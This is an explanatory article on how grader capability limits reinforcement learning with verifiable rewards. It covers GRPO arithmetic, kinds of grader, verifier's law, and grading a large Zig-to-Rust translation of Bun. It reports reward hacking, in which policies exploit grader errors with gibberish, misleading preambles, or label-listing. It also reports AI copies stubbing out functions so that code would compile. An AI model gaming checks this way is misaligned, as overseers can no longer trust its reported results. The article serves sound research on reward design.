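# How Grader Capability Limits What Can Be Verified in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

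## What does the grader do in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results can be checked by something other than the model. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts the same problem several times. A grader turns each attempt into a reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be ten lines of code, a suite of tests, a second language model or a person. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, programming and instructions with precise requirements, and it is a central step in training "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer.

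The grader scores the policy's outputs, and the policy learns only from those scores, without being shown how to solve the problem. The grader therefore has to be able to tell better outputs from worse ones, and how hard that is varies widely between tasks. A grader can check a sum by comparing two numbers, but it may need the skill of an expert engineer to judge whether a translated program of many thousand lines still does what the original did.

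### The training loop

Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, boils the procedure down to sampling answers, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones, and going round again over the same data. In a little more detail:

1. The policy receives a prompt, for instance a competition problem with a known answer.
2. It writes several complete outputs. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the outputs differ, and with luck some of them are right.
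3. The grader gives each output a number, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. An optimisation algorithm shifts the weights slightly, so that the better-graded outputs become more probable and the worse-graded ones less.

The changed policy then produces the next outputs. People call this kind of training on-policy because the model learns from its own current attempts rather than from a fixed set of examples.

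*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes training its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The grader checked the final answer and the format, but not the quality of the reasoning that led to the answer.

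### A worked example with GRPO

Step 4 needs a standard of comparison. A pass tells us little on a problem that the policy always solves and a great deal on one that it nearly always fails. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), handles this by training a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network and compares each output with the others written for the same prompt:

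advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because each of the two right answers is pushed up more strongly than each of the six wrong answers is pushed down.

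With pass/fail grades, if a share p of the group passes, every pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and every fail gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among eight gets +2.65, while seven successes get only +0.38 each and the lone failure gets −2.65. Rare results move the policy most, so one mistaken grade can have a large effect in a group where nearly all the other grades agree.

Two other parts of GRPO keep the updates small. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated them. GRPO clips the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities so that no single output can change the policy too much. The original version also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference copy of the model, though some later variants omit this penalty.

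The basic version of GRPO grades only the finished output and gives every token in it the same advantage. If an output reaches the right answer through a bad step, training reinforces that step too. *DeepSeekMath* reports better results from grading each step separately, but the grader then has to judge the working as well as the answer.

If all eight answers get the same grade, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The formula would then divide zero by zero, which implementations avoid in different ways. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets the normalised rewards to zero in this case. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect answer. With any of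 these methods, the policy learns nothing from that prompt's grades.

A grader that cannot tell apart eight answers of very different quality gives them all the same grade, and the policy then learns no more from them than from eight identical answers. Equal grades are usually taken to mean that the prompt is too easy or too hard for the current policy, but they can also occur because the grader cannot distinguish the answers.

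### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer match, which compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer (a known correct answer that the policy does not see). The policy has to put its answer in an agreed place so that a program can find it. Lambert's example asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short text-matching rule extracts the number from a box at the end of the response and compares it with 77. The program doesn't calculate the sum, so someone has to know the answer beforehand.

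A test suite runs the policy's code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. It needs no reference solution, and many different programs can pass. How well it grades depends on the inputs, and choosing them well can take work. DeepSeek, for example, had 7,655 programming problems from two competition sites that do not publish their tests. It used an earlier language model to write programs that generate candidate tests, discarded the tests that known-correct submissions failed, and kept those that caught known-wrong ones. Answer matches and test suites are both rule-based graders, which are fixed programs that apply the same check every time.

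A scalar reward model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older practice in which developers train a model on preferences between pairs of responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, with no written reasoning. It has no reference answer, so its scores depend on what it learned about quality in training. *DeepSeek-R1* trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs that another language model had ranked. The number can reflect usefulness, but it can also reflect other traits that preferred responses happened to share, such as length, so the team matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset.

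A model grader is a language model that reads the output and gives a verdict, usually after some reasoning. If it has a reference answer, it mainly has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing; otherwise, it has to work out for itself whether the output is right. Developers often give it a rubric, a list of criteria that splits one large judgement into several smaller ones. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a language model scores each criterion separately, and the main reward is the weighted average of those scores. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a report that meets only the first and third criteria would score 4/6, or 0.67. The rest of the training loop is ordinary GRPO.

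Large-scale training now also uses model graders and rubrics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, but replaces scalar reward models with rubrics and a model grader for tasks that are hard to check. The grader is the policy network itself, which is trained to judge as well as to answer. The developers report that this gives robust scores with few human annotations. Using the same network for both roles also ties the grader's ability to the policy's.

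Finally, a person can grade. Someone with enough expertise and time can examine anything, including the code, the running program, and the purpose behind the request. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, rates expert review as faithful to what people want and hard to game, but impossible to scale. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, for example, required more than five million grades, with 512 outputs at each of 10,400 steps. *The Verification Horizon* partly avoids this problem by extracting training signals from the feedback users leave during ordinary work.

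### What "verifiable" refers to

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced the name RLVR. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct output and 0 otherwise. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with testable constraints. The optimiser was PPO rather than GRPO. Gains were modest, with the smaller model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rising from 84.3% to 87.6%. The idea was older than the name, since several groups had rewarded correct reasoning in 2022 and 2023. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and *DeepSeek-R1* were the first successful deployments of this type of training, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

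Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits arithmetic, where each problem has one correct answer, but it fits programming badly, because countless programs are correct and the trainer has a way to check them rather than a single right answer. "RL with Verifiable Rewards" is a better name, but it can still suggest that whether a task is verifiable depends only on the task.

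Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had single-term numerical answers that a rule could check. Across a wider range of subjects, including medicine, law and economics, the share was 45.4%. The remaining questions had correct answers written by experts, but these were phrases and sentences that a string comparison cannot handle. When the researchers gave language models the reference answers and asked them to mark responses right or wrong, two different models agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the mixed subjects). Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, but the agreement was good enough for the team to train on questions that a rule-based grader could not have marked reliably.

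The same question can be verifiable for one grader and unverifiable for another, and removing the reference answer can change which graders are able to verify it. "Verifiable" therefore describes a task together with a grader and the information that grader has. The same caution applies to "verifier's law", the rule of thumb that models learn a task more easily the easier it is to check, because ease of checking also depends on the grader and its information.

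### How graders go wrong

A grader that returns pass or fail can fail a correct output, which is a false rejection, or pass a wrong one, which is a false acceptance. Papers on RLVR, such as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), usually call these false negatives and false positives. As an example of false rejection, the Qwen Team found programming tasks whose tests had a typo in the expected output, so a correctly spelled solution would fail. Either mistake affects the training update, which then discourages a correct output or encourages a wrong one.

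*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls a wrong output that passes the grader an accepted error. Lambert's textbook example of a test suite happens to allow one. The task is to write a function for the Fibonacci numbers, and the tests check positions 0, 1 and 10, where the correct values are 0, 1 and 55. A function that returns its input for 0 and 1, and 55 for everything else, passes all three tests but is wrong for almost every input. If this function ever appears in a sample, it earns the same reward as a correct one, even though nobody would expect a policy to write it deliberately at the start of training.

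Reward hacking is a pattern over the course of training in which the reward rises while performance on the intended task falls, because the policy exploits the grader's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case in which the team trained against its helpfulness reward model and the reward kept climbing while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. The team therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, and it did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks at all.

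Models can also exploit rule-based graders. Moya and colleagues cite experiments in which a model sees labelled examples and has to infer the rule that explains them. The grader only checks whether the response labels those examples correctly, so models trained against it often list the labels one by one instead of giving a rule.

The term "reward hacking" is used in different ways. The Qwen Team applies it to any case where an agent actively games the check, for instance by fetching the real fix from the internet, whether or not performance falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to runs with a weak model grader in which the training reward rose while the score from a separate reference panel of judges levelled off. A plateau is a milder failure than a decline, but in both cases the grader keeps giving higher rewards when other judges see no improvement.

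## Why does checking a short answer take little judgement, and when does that stop?

The less a grader has to work out, the fewer chances it has to go wrong. For example, solving a Sudoku means trying many digits against the rules, but anyone can check a finished grid by confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve.

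Answers to web research questions are also often easier to check than to find. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. In one, the answer is a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a famous record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Someone starting from the question has thousands of games to consider, but someone given a candidate only has to look up a few facts. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports how many searches and other tool calls language models made on such questions. GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. On GAIA, an easier benchmark, the difference was smaller, with 17.4 calls to find an answer and 10.6 to check one. These counts measure effort, and a check that takes few calls can still reach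 the wrong verdict.

For other tasks, checking takes about as much work as solving. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious check is to do the sum again. Zeng and colleagues give the product of two large matrices as another example, but the work needed to check it depends on the method. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that the product can be checked by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector of 0s and 1s and comparing the results, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product passes one such test at most half the time, and passes twenty independent tests less than once in a million.

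### Verifier's law

Verifier's law is Wei's generalisation from this asymmetry. In its full form, the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for a task to be verifiable in this sense:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
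3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The grader can rank solutions by quality, rather than only passing or failing them.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has worked on problems of this kind. A program can check that the eleven hexagons fit and measure the outer one, so it can determine which of two solutions is better without knowing the smallest possible size.

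The word "proportional" is stronger than the evidence supports. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with, so we can't tell from the record how much more slowly AI would have improved on them.

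The condition about speed also looks less strict than the others. *RLVP* (2026) describes training on theorem proving in which the hardware running the model generated a proof step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for a separate program to check it. The paper's remedy is to run many checkers alongside each processor. Slow checking made training more expensive but not impossible. More hardware doesn't help with the fourth condition, because running more copies of an inaccurate grader doesn't make its verdicts more accurate.

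### Who does the hard work?

Grading against an answer key or a good test suite is easy because someone did the difficult work before training began, which Wei calls front-loading. The grader doesn't need the skill it took to write the key or the tests.

The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* uses the term "privileged information" for material, such as an answer key, that helps with grading and that we don't know how to produce from the problem and the proposed solution alone. According to the post, checking the final answer to a competition problem without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. A grader that sees only the final number has little evidence to judge it by, but one that also sees the policy's written working can follow the derivation and look for a mistake.

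In other tasks the grader needs no privileged information, because it can check the answer from the problem itself. Suppose the policy has to write 8,051 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and answers 83 × 97. The grader can check this by multiplying, so nobody needs to have factorised 8,051 beforehand. The grader must also check every condition in the request, because a program that only multiplied would accept 1 × 8,051.

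*RLVE* (2025) builds training problems that programs can grade. In one kind, called SAT, the policy has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The grader substitutes the values and evaluates the formula, so the developers don't have to write a slow program that solves it. This allows training on problems that no person has solved. SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, makes a "yes" answer quick to check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also connects NP to verifiable tasks. But if the policy answers that a formula has no solution, nobody knows a comparably short check that works for every formula.

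In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 37 language models check answers without an answer key, using nine benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of those the grader accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, SAT, school mathematics and AIME problems than for questions about science, social science or everyday knowledge. Checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one. The gains in mathematics were larger than *Rethinking Verifiability* would suggest, although Lu, Teehan and colleagues suspect that some of the models had seen similar AIME problems in training.

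### When correct answers look different

An answer key only helps if the grader can recognise that two answers are the same. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular rule-based graders on mathematics problems with short answers. More than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, but they passed only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one difficult dataset. Rules can miss that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that 3 hours is 180 minutes. *TinyV* (2025) found that the main cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also found more false rejections with stronger policies, which solve harder problems whose answers the rules handle badly.

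A longer expression can be written in more ways, so a rule-based grader is more likely to reject a correct answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They found that math-verify, a widely used rule-based grader built on the symbolic algebra library SymPy, often rejected correct answers of this kind. In their first example, the model wrote the terms in a different order, giving 1/(2π(v² + 1)) · e^(−u/2) where the reference has 1/(2π) · 1/(1 + v²) · e^(−u/2). In the second, the reference has −4ni and the response has −4in, with the imaginary unit i upright in one and italic in the other. In the third, the reference multiplies together the terms 1/(1 − tⁿ) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the model used the letter m instead of n and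 left out the reference's opening words, "The generating function is".

A mathematics student would accept all three. SymPy can easily reorder a sum, so some of the trouble probably arises earlier, when the program converts typeset text into algebra. Judging the renamed variable also takes some mathematical understanding. Here n and m are only placeholders, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. If n stood for a quantity defined in the question, the replacement would be an error.

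A language model can usually tell these cases apart. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models marking free-form answers against a reference were significantly more accurate than models judging without one. However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that models often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned. Most real answer keys contain few such contradictions, so the effect in RL training is probably smaller. It would matter most on questions that most models get wrong.

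### The Principia experiment

To measure how much the choice of grader matters for such answers, Aggarwal and colleagues first built a test for graders, Principia VerifyBench. They took 200 answers on which math-verify and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, disagreed, half passed only by math-verify and half only by o3. Eight people then judged whether the answers matched the references, with two people judging each answer, and the team kept the 168 answers on which both agreed.

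The test contains only answers on which o3 and math-verify disagreed, so it is harder than an average set of answers. Whenever o3 was right, math-verify was wrong, so o3's 94.05% agreement with the human labels left math-verify with 5.95%. Math-verify's score is therefore not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary answers. The other graders' scores are easier to interpret. General-verifier, a small model of 1.5 billion parameters fine-tuned to mark answers, agreed with the human labels 82.74% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, agreed 95.24% of the time.

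The team then trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, in six GRPO runs, using three graders and two datasets. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, many with short numerical answers. The Principia Collection has 248,748 synthetic graduate-level problems, all asking for complex mathematical objects. The scores below are averages over eight test sets. Four require mathematical objects, two are multiple-choice and two are AIME papers.

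| Grader used in training | After training on DeepScaleR | After training on the Principia Collection |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| math-verify (rule-based) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier (small model) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large model) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

When the answers were short, policies trained with the best and worst graders scored less than two points apart. When the answers were mathematical objects, the gap was more than 22 points, and the policy trained with the small model grader did worse than before training. That policy also got worse at some short-answer questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.42%, although its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 18.09% to 31.09%.

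An agreement rate of 82.74% on Principia VerifyBench can overstate how reliable a grader's passes would be in training. Nearly half the benchmark's answers were correct, whereas the untrained policy got only about one in nine right on the paper's own test of such problems. When most answers are wrong, even a modest false acceptance rate can make most of the passes wrong. The published figures for general-verifier imply that it passed about 93% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones. If those rates held during training and the policy was right 10% of the time, the grader would pass 93 correct answers and 135 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so about three in five rewards would go to wrong answers. GPT-OSS-120B passed 92% of the correct answers and only about 2% of the wrong ones. Under the same assumptions, it would pass 92 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, so about one in six rewards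 would go to wrong answers. Both graders probably did better than this in training, where the average answer was easier to judge.

This still doesn't explain why the policy got worse. If the mistakes had been random, a correct answer would have passed about six times as often as a wrong one, and the policy should have improved slowly. Its fall below the starting point suggests that it found particular kinds of wrong answer that general-verifier passed reliably. Aggarwal and colleagues speculate only that GPT-OSS-120B did better because it is better at recognising equivalent objects. Huang and colleagues tested the small grader more directly by giving it deliberately bad answers. It passed 18.1% of those made of gibberish and 22.1% of those that began with a misleading preamble, such as a claim that the answer was correct. In one of their training runs, with a different grader of the same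 size, the policy learned to answer with a single bracket or long, meaningless text, and its accuracy collapsed.

Math-verify tends to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. It rarely passes a wrong short answer. If that also held for the Principia problems, its main effect was to withhold rewards the policy had earned, which would fit the small gain of three points.

The experiment favoured GPT-OSS-120B in one respect, because that model had also written the answer key. It answered each problem eight times and compared the answers in pairs, and the team used an answer as the reference only if at least five of the eight agreed. Some comparisons contradicted one another, such as when A matched B and B matched C but A didn't match C, and the team needed an extra procedure to resolve them. Writing the key therefore took a capable grader too, and GPT-OSS-120B may have been better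 at matching answers to a key in its own style. The paper also gives only one result for each setting, so the small differences on DeepScaleR could be chance. Neither the model's advantage nor chance seems enough to explain a gap of 22 points.

A developer without a strong grader can often choose problems with simpler answers. Training on DeepScaleR with math-verify as the grader came within about three points of the best result in the table. The team also generated problems on the same subjects as the Principia Collection but with numerical answers. Training on these gave an average of 31.19, close to the 31.80 from problems whose answers are mathematical objects. Multiple-choice versions averaged only 25.15, and the team suspects that the policy learned to work backwards from the options.

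### Tasks that take longer to check than to do

Many tasks can't be rewritten to have a numerical answer, and some are harder to check than to do. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. It takes a moment to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but years to find out whether it would benefit the general population. Zeng and colleagues add that code may be quick to write, but showing that it has no vulnerabilities can require a full audit. This weakens Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, because a layperson can see that the pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

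Verifier's law is about how hard a solution is to check, not how that compares with producing one, so these tasks are not strictly exceptions to it. A computer can check a 900-digit sum almost instantly, so the sum makes a good training task even though checking and solving it take the same work. The proof steps in *RLVP* took longer to check than to generate, and training still went ahead. The diet is different because the information needed to grade it does not exist yet, and a more capable grader could not supply it.

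How well a grader can check an essay depends heavily on whether it has the sources. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three language models to find errors in text, first without the source material and then with it. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Having the sources made more difference here than the choice of model, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one case, a system had answered that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A grader that saw only this careful-looking answer found nothing wrong, but when it could read the sources, it found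 the price range that the system had missed.

The grader also doesn't need to read the whole source. With only the most relevant 11%, it could still find 98% of the errors that a grader with the full source would find. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed, so these measurements deserve more trust than the theory.

A reference answer is much less useful for this kind of writing. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct reference summary to a news article, it removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought. The reference alone was no better than having nothing to compare with. A good summary can differ from the reference in content and wording, so a difference is weak evidence of an error. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer.

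Developers can also settle for a grader that finds faults without certifying that the work is good. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training with such checks, such as whether an output breaks a required format or contains a specific error that a language model can point to. An essay that passes these checks may still be dull or badly argued. And if readers disagree about what makes an essay good, essay writing fails the first of Wei's conditions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that no fixed pass/fail grader, however capable, can be perfectly accurate on tasks with such disagreement.

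The table below sets out what a grader still has to know about five kinds of output, even with good material to check against.

| Output | Material that helps | What the grader must still know |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The correct value | Which forms and units are equal, such as 0.5π and 90° |
| Formula | A correct expression | Which changes of order, notation and variable names leave the meaning the same |
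| Proof | The exact statement to prove, and perhaps an expert's proof | Whether each step follows, even if the proof takes an unfamiliar route (a proof checker can do this for proofs in a formal language) |
| Essay | The sources and a list of criteria | Whether the sources support each claim, which omissions matter, and what readers value |
| Program | A specification and a test suite | What the program should do on inputs that the tests leave out |

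## Why is a large code translation hard to grade?

When a program is translated from one programming language into another, the grader can run the original to find out what the translation should do with a given input. This makes the task seem well suited to RLVR, but each run checks only one input, and a large program can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Outputs also don't show some of the qualities of a good translation, such as whether people can maintain the code.

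One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, runs tests and prepares code for websites. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate it from Zig to Rust. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that contain such mistakes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the old code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result looking good. Sumner was using a finished model, not training one, but anyone who wanted to reward a policy for such work would also need a way to tell whether the new program is correct.

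### What a good translation must get right

Behavioural equivalence means that two programs do the same thing on every input that matters. Most people would name this requirement first, but a team that intends to use the new program also needs the other five in this table.

| Requirement | Checks that exist | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural equivalence | Tests, and runs of both programs on the same inputs | Which inputs matter, and which differences are improvements |
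| Error handling | Tests that supply malformed input or make a disk or network fail | Which failures to provoke, and whether the program should stop, report the problem or carry on |
| Memory safety | The Rust compiler, and tools that watch memory while the program runs | Whether code exempt from the compiler's rules is safe however other code calls it |
| Concurrency (several things happening at once) | Stress tests, and tools that try many orders of events | Which orders can occur, and which part of the program owns shared data at each moment |
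| Speed | Measurements of time and memory | Which workloads resemble real use, and how much slowdown is acceptable |
| Maintainability | Programs that flag bad style, duplication or outdated constructs | Whether a person could understand the code and change it safely |

The old program is an imperfect answer key even for the first row. According to Sumner, the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig release still has, so a faithful translation would be worse on the inputs that trigger them. One of Bun's tests raises a similar problem for error handling. It gives a document nested 25,000 levels deep to the parser for TOML, a format for settings files, and requires the parser to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust parser used less memory for each level, so it read the document successfully and failed the test. An engineer can see that whoever wrote the test wanted to prevent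 a crash, and that none occurred.

Checking concurrency can require knowledge that isn't in the code under review. In one translated function, the program hands a pipe (a channel to another process) to a library, which closes it a moment later. The Rust code freed the pipe's memory immediately, so the library would have used the memory after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but another copy of Claude caught the fault. That copy had only the changed lines and instructions to assume they were wrong, so it had to know already that the library closes the pipe after a delay.

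Speed and memory use are easier to measure. In Sumner's benchmarks, the new version served 2.8% to 4.8% more web requests per second, and after 2,000 builds of the same project it used 609 MB of memory, compared with 6,745 MB for the old version. Someone still had to choose which workloads to measure.

No comparable number exists for maintainability. Sumner asked for Rust that closely resembled the original Zig so that his team would recognise it, and he reports that they do. Prisma, whose hosting service runs on the new version, found the new code easier to contribute to than the old. It also thinks the parts that don't read like normal Rust need reworking, in pieces small enough for a person to reason about. A grader would have to decide whether code familiar to its current maintainers is better than code that a newcomer who knows Rust would prefer.

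### Why no program can decide equivalence in every case

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers questions about what programs do. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer it correctly every time. The theorem applies to whether two programs behave the same way, but not to questions about the text of the code, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which a computer can easily answer.

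No checker can always decide whether two programs behave the same. Suppose one could. Program A prints 0 and stops. Program B runs some other program, P, discards anything P prints, and then prints 0. B behaves like A exactly when P finishes, so the checker could decide, for every P, whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

A language model is itself a program, so the theorem also rules out a model grader that is right about every pair, however capable it becomes. The theorem still allows proofs that two particular programs are equivalent, and it allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A more capable grader could settle more of the pairs that people care about.

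The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so in principle someone could compare two real programs by running both on every possible input. But a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years.

It is much easier to show that two programs differ than to show that they are equivalent. A single input on which both finish and give different results proves a difference, while proving equivalence requires an argument that covers all inputs. Practical graders therefore mostly look for differences, and treat a long search that finds none as evidence of equivalence.

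### What graders do instead

The simplest search runs an ordinary suite of input-output tests. Differential testing doesn't need expected outputs, because it runs the old and new programs on the same inputs, often machine-generated, and compares the results. It does need a working copy of the old program, and the grader must be set up to ignore some differences, such as the time of day in a log. It also counts the old program's bugs as correct behaviour.

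A project's own test suite usually has better-chosen inputs, since programmers tend to add a test after something has broken. Bun's suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and runs Bun from the outside, so Sumner could use the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. If a suite is written in the language the team is leaving, someone has to translate the tests too, and the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and the test that should catch it.

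A formal proof can cover every input to a small part of the code. *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding* (Wu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) illustrates equivalence with a C function that adds up the whole numbers below a given count. An optimising compiler replaces its loop with the formula count × (count − 1) ÷ 2. Suppose a policy uses that formula when it translates the function into Java, with ordinary 32-bit integers, which can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. When the count is 46,342, the product count × (count − 1) is 2,147,534,622, which is too large and wraps round to a negative number. The translation then returns −1,073,716,337 instead of 1,073,767,311.

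Tests with counts of 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 would all pass. Differential testing with counts drawn from the whole 32-bit range would probably find the fault within a few tries. A proof tool would turn both functions into logical statements and search for a count on which they disagree. If it could show that there is none, the functions would be equivalent for every count. (The compiler's version avoids the fault by multiplying with 33 bits.)

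Proofs get much harder as programs grow. A person often has to state what stays true on each pass through a loop. A program like Bun also depends on the operating system, the network and a JavaScript engine written in C++, and a proof about all of Bun would need an exact description of how each of these behaves.

### How many faults do tests miss?

Suppose a share p of all inputs triggers a fault, and the tests pick their inputs independently and at random. The chance that the fault survives n tests is

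(1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in 1,000 triggers a fault, 100 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰). The chance is still 37% with 1,000 tests, and lowering it to 5% takes about 3,000. A large program can have many such faults. If it has twenty, 1,000 tests will miss seven of them on average, and the chance of finding all twenty is about one in 10,000. If only one input in a million triggers a fault, 1,000 tests will miss it 99.9% of the time.

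These numbers are only a rough guide because real faults are not spread at random over the inputs. They tend to sit at boundaries, where a number becomes too large, a list is empty or a file has an odd length. Others appear only on one operating system or after the program has run for days. The value of p also depends on how the tester picks inputs. For the Java function, p is zero if every count is below 46,342. (1 − p)ⁿ is then 1 for any n, so a million such tests would be no better than four. Many tests also resemble one another, and test writers tend to leave out cases they didn't think of, so large test counts are hard to interpret.

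### How Sumner checked the port, and what turned up later

Once the translated files existed, the first check was the compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors. Copies of Claude worked through them in parallel. Some copies removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stubs. The stubs compiled but did nothing useful, so a grader that rewarded compiling would have rewarded them. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions so that the reviewing copies would reject such workarounds.

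The next step was to run the test suite, which on one Linux system contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

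Two copies of Claude also reviewed every change, and Sumner read parts of the Zig and Rust side by side, but there was too much code for him to read it all. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an independent study of the merge, reports 1,009,257 added lines. One person reading 400 lines an hour, which is quick for careful review, would need about 2,500 hours. In RLVR with groups of eight outputs, a person would need about 20,000 hours to grade the attempts at a single prompt.

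After the merge, the team added 11 rounds of security review. It also added continuous fuzzing, in which a program generates inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. The fuzzer has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes, some of which may be for bugs that were already in the Zig version.

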